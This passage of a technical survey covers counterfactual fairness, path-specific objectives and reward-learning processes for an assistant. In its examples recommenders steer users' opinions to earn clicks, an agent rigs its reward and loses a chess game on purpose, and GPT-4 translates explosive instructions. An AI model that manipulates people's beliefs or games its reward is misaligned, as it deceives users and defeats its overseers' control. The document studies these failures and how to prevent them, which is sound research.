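In the example, D is the exclusive-or of S and a coin flip, so it is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. If W contains neither the coin flip nor the decision, and the other variables are independent of both, each probability in the second condition is ½, so the second and third conditions hold. But D_0 and D_1 always differ, so P(D_0 = D_1) is 0, the largest possible violation of the first condition.

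The first condition always implies the second. Fawkes and Evans prove that the second guarantees the first only if W includes or fixes the decision. A deterministic assistant meets this requirement if W is the whole file. X and S then determine D, so the left side of Kusner and colleagues' definition is 0 or 1, and the right side can equal it only if the decision stays the same. The difference between the two conditions matters for assistants that randomise.

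Kusner and colleagues considered the strict version and rejected it, partly because they were unsure whether independent randomness in a decision is unfair. Their choice seems reasonable when the assistant flips a real coin, since both groups face the same lottery. But the "coin" may be a fact about the customer that nobody recorded, such as the time of arrival in the morning rule described earlier. That rule passes the second condition if W leaves out the time of arrival and fails if W includes it. Kusner and colleagues themselves warn against requirements that constrain only averages, because half the population could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefits from it.

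### Which independences follow

The link between invariance and independence is a valid adjustment set. This is a set of variables W that lets one calculate the effect of an intervention from observed frequencies:

P(D_s = d) = Σ_w P(D = d | W = w, S = s) P(W = w).

In a causal diagram, W must block every path between S and D except those that follow the arrows from S to D, and it must contain nothing that lies on or downstream of those directed paths. If D is invariant in either of the first two senses, then D ⊥ S | W for a valid adjustment set W (in the distributional case, W must be among the variables in the condition). The proof by Fawkes and Evans takes a few steps:

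P(D = d | w, s′) = P(D_{s′} = d | w, s′) = P(D_{s′} = d | w, s) = P(D_s = d | w, s) = P(D = d | w, s).

The first and last equalities hold because a customer's actual decision is the counterfactual decision for their actual group. The second holds because W is an adjustment set, and the third follows from the invariance.

If nothing causes both S and D, the empty set is valid and invariance implies D ⊥ S, known in the fairness literature as demographic parity. The earlier loan table had the diagram S → Y → D, and its two groups received offers at different rates. If that diagram is right, the assistant is counterfactually unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) concludes that, for university admissions, any valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness when S and D have no common causes. Such a test can show that a decision is unfair, but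 not that it is fair.

A different diagram implies a different condition. Suppose reliable customers build up better files, S also affects the file, and S and reliability Y are related only because family wealth influences both. Conditioning on Y then blocks the only path from S to D that does not follow the arrows, so invariance implies D ⊥ S | Y, or "equalised odds". The loan table satisfies this condition, so the same figures prove unfairness under the first diagram but are compatible with fairness under the second. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for making models robust to changes in the source of their data, restates a theorem of Veitch and colleagues that makes the same distinction. An invariant model that predicts an outcome from its effects must satisfy the conditional independence, and one that predicts an outcome from its causes must satisfy the unconditional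 independence, D ⊥ S, if the data have no selection effects.

Invariance does not in general imply D ⊥ S | X, where X is the customer's file. In the credit-score example, two customers both score 580, but the fair assistant makes an offer only to the one in group 1, because that customer has N = 620 and the one in group 0 has N = 580. An auditor who demanded equal treatment for equal scores would reject the fair assistant. X is not a valid adjustment set because it lies downstream of S.

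### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

Independence can be enough for the second of the three conditions. If W is a valid adjustment set, D ⊥ S | W is equivalent to D having the same distribution under both values of S, given W. For the first condition, Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences implies any bound on P(D_0 = D_1), even if D is binary.

They show this with a model that contains only S and D, both binary, and an arrow from S to D. Once the noise is fixed, D is a function of S, and there are only four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}. So each customer is one of four types: refused in either group, offered a loan in either group, offered one only in group 1, or offered one only in group 0. Let p be the share of refusals, which must be the same in both groups if D ⊥ S. Let λ be the share of customers who would face a refusal in either group. The four shares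 are then λ, 1 − 2p + λ, p − λ and p − λ, and

P(D_0 = D_1) = 1 − 2p + 2λ.

The observed frequencies fix p but not λ, which can lie anywhere between the larger of 0 and 2p − 1, and p. With p = 0.3, each of the following models produces the same data:

| Type of customer | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in either group | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Offer in either group | 70% | 55% | 40% |
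| Offer only in group 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Offer only in group 0 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Same decision in both groups | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The 40% minimum comes from the refusal rate, not from the independence. If the bank refused only 1% of each group, at least 98% of customers would get the same decision either way. At p = ½ the minimum disappears, and P(D_0 = D_1) can be anything from 0 to 1. Adding variables does not restore the minimum, because the new variables can all be independent of S, of D and of one another. The model then satisfies every possible independence between separate variables and still puts no limit on how often changing S would change D.

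A functional dependence is stronger. If D is a function of the customer's age, which can be written D ⊥ D | age, and both groups include customers of every age, then changing S cannot change D as long as S does not affect age. That last condition is a causal assumption, which no independence statement contains.

Fawkes and Evans's results suggest how a designer can use counterfactual fairness in the implication problem, though they do not discuss that problem themselves. Given an agreed causal diagram, the designer can take as premises the independences that counterfactual fairness implies, and anything that follows from them holds for every fair policy. However, the designer cannot derive counterfactual fairness from a list of independences between separate variables, however long.

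Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the implied independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example with p = 0.3, λ could be any number from 0 to 0.3, but the decision is invariant only when λ = 0.3. If λ were drawn from a continuous distribution, it would equal 0.3 with probability zero. But developers don't design a bank's assistant at random, and one who bases its decisions only on age makes them invariant on purpose. The result is mainly a warning to auditors who see the decisions but not the program.

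### When the decision must be constant

Another of Fawkes and Evans's results is harder to avoid, because a developer can choose the equation for D but not the equations for the rest of the file. For almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions of the file are those that depend only on variables that S does not affect. If S affects every variable in the file, the assistant must treat everybody alike, apart from any private randomness.

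To prove this, take a rule that uses an affected variable V. For some contents of the rest of the file, two values of V lead to different decisions. We can construct a model in which S switches V between those two values, and in that model the rule is not invariant, so P(D_0 = D_1) < 1. This probability is a polynomial in the probabilities of the noise terms, and a polynomial that differs from 1 at some point equals 1 only on a set of measure zero. With finitely many variables and values there are finitely many rules, so the exceptional models for all the rules together also have measure zero.

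An exception adapted from Fawkes and Evans is X = 2S + N, where N is 0 or 1 and the assistant makes an offer if X is even. Changing S moves X by 2, so it never changes the decision. The rule X + 40S ≥ 600 is another exception, since S moves everyone's score by exactly 40 points. If it moved some scores by 41 points, a customer with N = 600 could receive an offer in group 0 and a refusal in group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues' college would escape its constraint in the same way if all scores shifted equally. The method that used the unexplained parts of law students' scores also relies on equal shifts, because it treats the effects of race and sex as fixed amounts.

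### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter base their claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity on two theorems. The first is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies D ⊥ S if the hidden traits it uses are independent of S. The second is that a predictor that satisfies D ⊥ S can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. To do this, they treat the old predictor's output as the customer's hidden trait and stipulate that S does not affect it. The new predictor returns that trait, so it is counterfactually fair.

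Silva argues that the second proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. In his counterexample, scores follow a bell curve in each group. The predictor returns the number of standard deviations by which a customer's score exceeds their own group's average, so its output has the same distribution in both groups. If a customer in group 0 has an output of 2, their output in group 1 would have a mean of 2ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores the same person would have in the two groups. The output would be 2 again if ρ = 1, but 1 on average if ρ = ½ and 0 on average if ρ = 0. We cannot determine ρ from data because we never observe the same person's score under both values of S.

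This counterexample does not contradict the second theorem, because the two rest on different causal models. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they chose their own causal model. Their theorem is a good argument against trusting a developer who supplies both the predictor and the causal model. It does not show that parity protects customers, because the developer cannot choose how a customer's life would have gone in another group. Applying their construction to the morning rule would make the decision itself the customer's "hidden trait", and the rule would count as fair.

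The first theorem also needs its assumption about hidden traits. The earlier assistant that decided by district is counterfactually fair but violates D ⊥ S, because district is related to the customer's group. Rosenblatt and Witter would object that a fair trait should not be related to race in this way. Kusner and colleagues suggested that a cause of a protected attribute should normally count as protected too, which would forbid deciding by district, but Silva stresses that the definition does not require this. The remaining disagreement is about which attributes deserve protection, and no theorem can settle it.

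*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence and concludes that counterfactual fairness has the same weaknesses as parity. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) instead makes the choice of causal model part of the definition, so two observers with different models can disagree about how far the same decisions violate a criterion.

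Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, show that under some assumptions counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a stronger form of parity, D ⊥ S | V. Here V is a hidden variable, such as a student's ability, that is assumed to be independent of S and that the file and S determine exactly. They also draw fresh noise for the counterfactual student, so a distracting neighbour who spoiled the real student's homework may be absent in the counterfactual case. Since V ⊥ S, the chain rule then gives D ⊥ S as well.

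This version of the requirement is a conditional independence statement, so it can be used directly in the implication problem. It also permits a simple correction. Suppose two groups are equally large and, among students of a certain ability, the 90th percentile of predicted grades is 80 in one group and 70 in the other. The corrected prediction for students at that percentile is 75 in both groups. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data. The correction depends on the assumption about V, and because it uses fresh noise, an individual student's prediction may still change.

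### Checking a decision system

Some recent tools check individual decisions instead of frequencies. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a program that searches for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and receive different labels. PyFair runs two copies of a neural network side by side and uses a solver to explore the possible paths through them. It found violations that ordinary testing missed, including some in networks that developers had already retrained to reduce bias. If the solver explores every path under an exact encoding, it can prove that no violating pair exists, but there are often too many paths for this to be practical.

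Huang and colleagues call these pairs violations of counterfactual fairness, but the search keeps the rest of the file fixed. In the credit-score example, the search would therefore pass the unfair rule X ≥ 600, which ignores S, and flag the fair rule X + 40S ≥ 600.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, take account of the causal diagram. In their example, a classifier gives a married man a 60% chance of a loan. To check whether it treats marital status unfairly, their rules change his status to "divorced" and remove his income and work experience, which marital status affects in the diagram. The classifier again gives 60%, so this case passes. But Kusner and colleagues' definition would recalculate his income instead of removing it, and the classifier might respond differently to a lower income than to a missing one.

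When the data and the causal diagram do not determine a counterfactual, an auditor can still try to bound it. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, list the causal diagrams that fit the data, discard those that contradict expert knowledge, and sample models from the rest to get a range for the size of an unfair effect. They applied the method to COMPAS, a system that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Changing race to African-American had a positive "spurious" effect on the score, meaning one that comes from shared causes such as birthplace rather than from race itself. Such a difference would fail a parity test but would not violate counterfactual fairness.

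Extra assumptions can also make part of the counterfactual model testable. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) studies models in which the noise can be recovered from the outcome and is independent of the treatment given some background variable. In the bank's case, the treatment would be S, the outcome would be the credit score, and the background variable would be age. To test the hypothesis that membership in group 1 lowers every score by 40 points, an auditor would add 40 to each score in that group and check whether the two groups then have the same score distribution at each age. If the gap is 40 points among young customers but 60 among older ones, the hypothesis fails. Even if the distributions match, the auditor still has to assume that the same equation holds at every age and that each customer's N would be the same in either group.

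## Path-specific objectives and non-manipulation

The bank's third requirement is that the assistant should gain nothing by changing what a customer believes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove any reason the agent has to influence beliefs. Rewarding the assistant for producing the right beliefs would be another way to prevent harm, but somebody would have to write down which beliefs are right.

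They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, and subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent may be able to alter the program that computes the reward, so that no reward can be enforced. The law may forbid the reward, as when an agent would profit from moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

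Removing an agent's reason to deliberately influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. For example, if a website makes users type out a long command before it deletes their files, the files are stable because accidental deletion is unlikely, but they are still manipulable because someone who wants them gone can type the command. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for cases like this.

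### Instrumental control incentives

A comment posted under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example of a recommender that can score more by changing a user's opinions. The recommender chooses five links to show the user one at a time, and it scores one point per click. The user leaves the site the first time they decline to click. They click a link about cats with probability 50%. They click a link about pandas with probability 40%, but reading one panda post changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click every later panda link.

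Five cat links bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda links bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, because everyone who clicks the first link clicks the rest. The recommender therefore shows pandas because of how the first post affects the user's opinion.

To state this exactly, let Z(d) be the value the delicate state would take under decision d, and let U(d, z) be the utility if the decision is d and something sets the delicate state to z. The ordinary objective is the average of U(d, Z(d)). Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define an incentive to control Z as follows. For every optimal policy, there must be some observations o of positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

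E[U(d\*, Z(d)) | o] ≠ E[U(d\*, Z(d\*)) | o],

where d\* is the decision the policy actually makes. Later work calls this an instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it with two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through Z and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through Z makes a difference to utility.

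In the example, d\* is to show pandas, which brings an average of 2 clicks. If the user saw the panda links but kept the opinion they would have had after seeing cats, the average would be 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.66. These averages differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion. A difference in either direction meets the definition, so an assistant that stays polite only because rudeness would drive customers away also has this incentive over what customers think.

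Carey and colleagues prove that a causal diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive over Z exactly when it contains a directed path D → … → Z → … → U, where D is the decision and U is the utility. Without such a path, no set of equations for the diagram can produce the incentive. If the path exists, some set of equations does, though the actual equations may not.

### Constructing the objective

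Designers usually cannot remove the path from the world, because showing posts does change opinions and opinions do affect clicks. They can remove it from the model in which the agent scores its options. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. Choose a default decision d₀.
2. Compute Z(d₀), the value the delicate state would have taken under the default.
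3. Score each real decision d by the average of U(d, Z(d₀)).

If the default is "show cats", a user who sees only cats keeps their original opinion of pandas, so the objective scores every panda link as having a 40% chance of a click.

| Links shown | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The recommender now shows cats. Z(d₀) is the same whatever the agent decides, so the scoring model has no directed path from the decision to Z, and the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for interactions of any length by assuming a policy for the agent's future actions and treating the current action as the only decision. The name "path-specific objectives" comes from Judea Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure how much one variable affects another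 along chosen paths of a diagram while the other paths carry the values they would have under a default.

The choice of default matters a great deal, because U(d, Z(d₀)) equals the ordinary utility when d = d₀. With "show pandas" as the default, the panda links would score 2 again and the recommender would go back to showing them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy and simulating how the delicate state would evolve under it. If designers cannot simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the state tends to change on its own, or freeze the state at its present value. Whatever they choose must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence the state returns.

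An agent trained this way can still respond to Z. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, which scores its actions as if the person stayed put, takes the long path. If it makes a random move one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then chooses the short path, so it earns 1.43 on average. Responding to Z is useful when the agent's surroundings change for reasons other than its own actions, but it also means that the agent treats the results of its own accidents as the new starting point.

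### The content-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Small neural networks recommend articles of 10 kinds to users of 10 kinds and earn a reward of 1 for each click. A click makes that kind of user more likely to appear again. Every recommendation also makes users slightly more interested in the kind of article they saw. The networks learn for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favors networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable.

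The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as an acceptable target, because they reasoned that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used for selection, computing it with substituted preferences. One version froze preferences at their starting values, another simulated them under random recommendations, and a third slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite kind of article at each step.

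Over 100 runs of each version, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with the ordinary score, and the simulation of random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, because even entirely random recommendations moved them. Accurate recommendations moved them faster, since an accurate network repeatedly shows the same user the same topic. The simulated users were designed to be unstable, so removing the incentive could remove only the part of the drift that selection had encouraged.

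### Independence of beliefs and decisions

The path-specific objective does not guarantee Z ⊥ D, which is the natural way to write the bank's third requirement. Suppose the recommender can also show football posts, which users click 60% of the time and which leave them hostile to other teams' supporters. Five football links score 1.38 with the original opinions put in, so the recommender shows them. The hostility adds nothing to the score, but the recommender still causes it. Farquhar and colleagues give the more worrying case of a user who is most interested in the very content that would radicalise them.

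Z ⊥ D would not be a good definition of non-manipulation either. A recommender that shows pandas to everybody satisfies it, because D is constant and a constant is independent of everything, but the recommender still changes the opinion of every user who clicks. A recommender that shows cats to people who already like cats violates Z ⊥ D even if its posts never change anyone's mind, because its decisions depend on their tastes.

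The independence Z(d₀) ⊥ D | O does hold by construction, because the substituted value Z(d₀) depends on the past and on noise in the world, while D depends on the agent's observations O and its private randomness. But this holds for every policy, including the panda policy, so it cannot distinguish a manipulative agent from an honest one. The path-specific objective changes how the agent scores its decisions. Having no instrumental control incentive is a statement about means in counterfactual situations, and is closer to the equal means of utility indifference than to conditional independence.

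Even as a statement about incentives, the guarantee is incomplete when several systems learn together. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common design in which one program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends on the action and not on its later effects on the world, so the diagram shows no incentive for the actor to control the world. But because the critic learns to predict actual rewards, the actor ends up choosing actions as if it were trying to control the world to get them.

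### When another variable carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman object that the substitution can fail even for a single agent with a single decision. Their example is a mobile game that chooses a new player's first opponent and profits when the player buys equipment. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning. The designers want to remove the game's incentive to change how players rank weapons, so they have it predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same.

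The match also teaches the player how to use the opponent's weapon. Suppose the choice is between an opponent with a longsword, which costs 5, and one with an equally effective but flashier mace, which costs 20 (the prices are invented). Facing the mace always changes both the player's ranking and their skills. Facing the longsword leaves the ranking alone and teaches sword skills. The game never sees a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the two weapons equally, although that is the player whose purchase it must predict. Two models fit everything it has seen:

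| Opponent's weapon | Actual purchase | Predicted with the old ranking, if rankings drive purchases | Predicted with the old ranking, if skills drive purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If the game learns the model in which skills drive purchases, the substitution has no effect and the game still chooses the opponent with the mace. Skill stands in for the ranking because each determines the other. If both weapons taught the same skills, skill would carry no information about the ranking and the substitution would work. Real data would contain some players who learn to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and whose behaviour then determines how the game treats everyone else.

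An author of the criticised paper replied in the comments that the absence of a control incentive means only that influencing the variable is not one of the agent's instrumental goals, and never meant that the variable was safe from influence. The word "instrumental" was added to the name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that shared information can lead to systematic influence without an incentive, and classify such influence as a failure of stability.

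This reply defends the definition fairly, but it doesn't help a designer much, because the player still ends up with the same mace and the same mistaken ranking. The stability assumption has to cover harm that looks exactly like manipulation. Another commenter suggested treating skill as delicate too, which would work in the example because both opponents would then score 5. But the more variables the designers replace with old values, the less well the game can predict purchases, and the commenter pointed out that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same thing more simply.

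### Effects that experiments cannot identify

In the mace example, an experimenter could answer the question by changing players' rankings without changing their skills. With longer interactions, even an experiment may not be enough. Let W record whether a user finishes the first article, and suppose that finishing it affects later clicks both directly and through the user's beliefs. The path-specific objective keeps the direct path, W → U, and cuts the path through beliefs, W → Z → U. Scoring a decision d therefore requires W(d) on the direct path and W(d₀) on the path through beliefs, for the same user with the same noise, but nobody can observe the same user under both decisions.

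Suppose half of all users finish the article under each decision, d and d₀, belief Z is a copy of W, and a user clicks the next link exactly when W and Z match. Every user then clicks under either decision. The path-specific score of d is the probability that W(d) = W(d₀), which is 1 if the same users finish the article under both decisions and 0 if a different half finishes under each. Trials of the two decisions give the same results in both cases, so they cannot determine the score, just as observed decisions did not determine the probability P(D_0 = D_1) in the discussion of counterfactual fairness.

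Farquhar and colleagues use a theorem of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, by which experiments cannot identify the effect if a variable like W has one path to the outcome that the objective keeps and another that it cuts. In their general model the ordinary state is such a variable from the first step onwards, so only effects over a single step can be identified. They reply that a designer can compute the effects in a simulator, where the equations are known, or in some cases bound them under milder assumptions. They also point out that all their approximations, accurate or not, remove the instrumental control incentive, because none lets the substituted value depend on the agent's action. A poor estimate of Z(d₀) therefore still leaves the agent with no incentive to change beliefs, but it may lead the agent to choose badly in every other respect.

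Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply in practice. Designers need a causal diagram, a way to observe beliefs, and a decision about which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly an ethical question. A recommender rarely has access to a user's original opinions. Carey and colleagues suggested learning them from data in which each user sees only one post, but a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objected that this would leave very little training data.

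### No effect and no intention

A stricter requirement would be that the assistant have no effect on beliefs, so that Z(d) = Z(d₀) for every decision d. This rules out side effects as well as deliberate influence. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a corresponding "impact incentive", which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence is useful to the agent or a by-product. The requirement is too strong for an assistant that talks to people. Correctly answering a customer's question about interest rates changes the customer's beliefs, so only an assistant that said nothing informative could comply.

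A requirement that rules out only intended outcomes would permit the correct answer. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say roughly that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended the payment. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

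Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which requires the outcome to lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. But an instrumental control incentive concerns what every optimal policy has in common, while intention concerns one policy and a particular outcome in particular circumstances. For example, if a user falls asleep with a video running, the recommender does not intend that viewing, because it would have happened whatever the recommender chose.

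The choice of variables limits what the definition can detect. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can keep its user watching either by matching their preference between comedy and drama or by showing something addictive. Both policies earn the same utility, and in both the recommender intends the user to watch. The definition can't distinguish them unless the model includes another variable for what addictive material does to the user.

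Intention has the advantage that an outsider can test for it, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple". A tester could similarly tell an assistant that the customer already holds a certain belief and check whether the assistant stops promoting it. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, though it is more likely that the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

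### Reward learning that an agent cannot influence

An agent that learns its reward from people has a special reason to manipulate them, because their answers decide what counts as success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, and achieving it is worth 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

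They call the learning process unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, from any point onwards. They call it uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment settles the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about that fact. Writing R for the reward function, M for the environment and H for the history of actions and observations, the condition is

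P(R | H) = Σ_M P(R | M) P(M | H).

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | The learning process |
|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate fair coin flip | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

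If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If they answer independently, each goal is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on which parent the child asks, not on any fact about the environment. A child who knows their answers in advance can then choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

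These definitions can be written as independence constraints. Unriggability is a form of mean independence, since only the average reward function must stay the same across policies. Uninfluenceability corresponds to a conditional independence statement, R ⊥ H | M. A designer could use this statement as a premise in the implication problem if the variables include the environment M.

A chess example shows how much manipulation the weaker condition can allow. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent may choose to invert the reward, so that it earns the point if its side loses. Under either choice, the reward is for a white win with probability ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent inverts the reward and then loses on purpose, which is much easier than winning. The reward function is independent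 of the choice to invert, but the choice and the coin together determine it. The two-coin assistant had the same structure, since its decisions looked independent of the attribute and of the button separately.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The reward functions in this uninfluenceable process may be odd. In the one they construct for the parents who answer independently, one environment's reward function is 1½ times the banker's minus half the doctor's. Since agents with the same expected rewards have the same optimal behaviour, some uninfluenceable process also leads an agent to invert its reward and lose at chess. So uninfluenceability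 is not enough, because the facts that determine the reward must also be the ones the designers care about.

Riggable processes lead to stranger behaviour. If asking the mother takes away 1 point under either goal, a child who knows the mother will say "banker" still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1. In a small grid simulation, an agent in this position walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the banker's money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and so stayed officially undecided. It then went for the money, which it valued at 4.9, although the true value under the doctor's goal was −0.1.

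The proposed remedy again uses a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by altering the envelope. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own construction, with the reward-learning process as the delicate state. The remedy conflicts with the aim of letting designers keep correcting an agent's goals. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so designers who want to keep making corrections must accept some risk of rigging or settle a great deal in advance.

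### Axioms of causal irrelevance

"The assistant has no effect on beliefs" is a causal statement, and it obeys different rules from "beliefs are independent of the decision". Galles and Pearl worked out the rules for such causal statements in *Axioms of Causal Relevance* (1997). They call X causally irrelevant to Y given W if changing X never changes Y while W is held fixed. This must be true for every setting of the noise, even when any other variables are also held fixed at any values.

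| Rule | Causal irrelevance | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| If X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X | Fails | Holds |
| If X is irrelevant to Y given W, it stays so given W and V | Holds | Fails |
| If X and V together are irrelevant to Y, so is X alone | Holds | Holds |
| If X is irrelevant to Y given V, and to V given Y, it is irrelevant to the pair | Holds | Fails |

The symmetry rule fails for causal irrelevance because a decision may change beliefs that do not affect the decision. The rule about fixing a further variable holds because the definition already covers every way of fixing other variables. The corresponding rule for independence fails for the two-coin assistant, whose decision is independent of the attribute until one learns whether somebody pressed the button.

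The last rule in the table fails for independence when Y and V are copies of each other and of X. Given either copy, the other adds no information about X, but together they reveal X completely. The causal version holds because causal diagrams have no cycles, so at least one of Y and V does not affect the other. Suppose Y does not affect V. Then fixing Y makes no difference to V, so X cannot change V. With V unchanged, X cannot change Y either.

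A message can be causally relevant to a customer's beliefs even if it changes neither their beliefs nor their notification setting. Suppose notifications are off, and the message would change the customer's beliefs if notifications were on. The message then affects neither variable, but it is still causally relevant to beliefs because the definition also considers what would happen if someone switched notifications on. The original rule inferred that a message is irrelevant to beliefs whenever it is irrelevant to beliefs and the notification setting together. Bonet (2001) showed that this inference needs the extra premise that the message is also irrelevant to beliefs when the notification setting is held fixed.

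Causal relevance also does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a customer's trust can be low, medium or high, the assistant can move it only between medium and high, and the customer leaves the bank only if trust is low. The assistant affects trust and trust affects the bank's profit, but the assistant cannot affect profit through trust. A path D → Z → U therefore permits an instrumental control incentive but does not guarantee one.

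Galles and Pearl also considered a weaker definition, which requires only that changing X leave the probabilities of Y the same. Only two trivial rules hold for this definition in general, unless one rules out effects that happen to cancel. Effects cancel in the morning rule, where changing a customer's group leaves the probability of an offer at one half but reverses the decision once the time of day is fixed. A designer who wants to reason from "no effect on beliefs" therefore has to say whether the effect must be absent for each customer or only on average, and cannot apply the rules for conditional independence to either version.

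## Rules for deriving one independence from others

Conditional independence obeys a small set of rules in every probability distribution, so a designer can work out some consequences of a specification without knowing any probabilities. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, proposed such rules as a framework for much of statistical inference. Wolfgang Spohn also studied them in connection with causality, and Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz in connection with graphs. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, list four, called the semi-graphoid rules. They hold for any separate groups of variables X, Y, W and Z:

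- Symmetry: X ⊥ Y | Z implies Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y carries no information about X, then X carries none about Y.
- Decomposition: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z. If two facts together carry no information about X, neither does one of them.
- Weak union: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ W | (Y, Z). If two facts together carry no information about X, learning one does not make the other informative.
- Contraction: X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Y, Z) together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If one fact carries no information about X, and a second adds none to the first, then the pair carries none.

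All of them follow from conditional mutual information. Symmetry holds because I(X;Y|Z) stays the same when X and Y change places. For the other three, take the chain rule with Z as a condition throughout:

I(X; (Y, W)|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y, Z).

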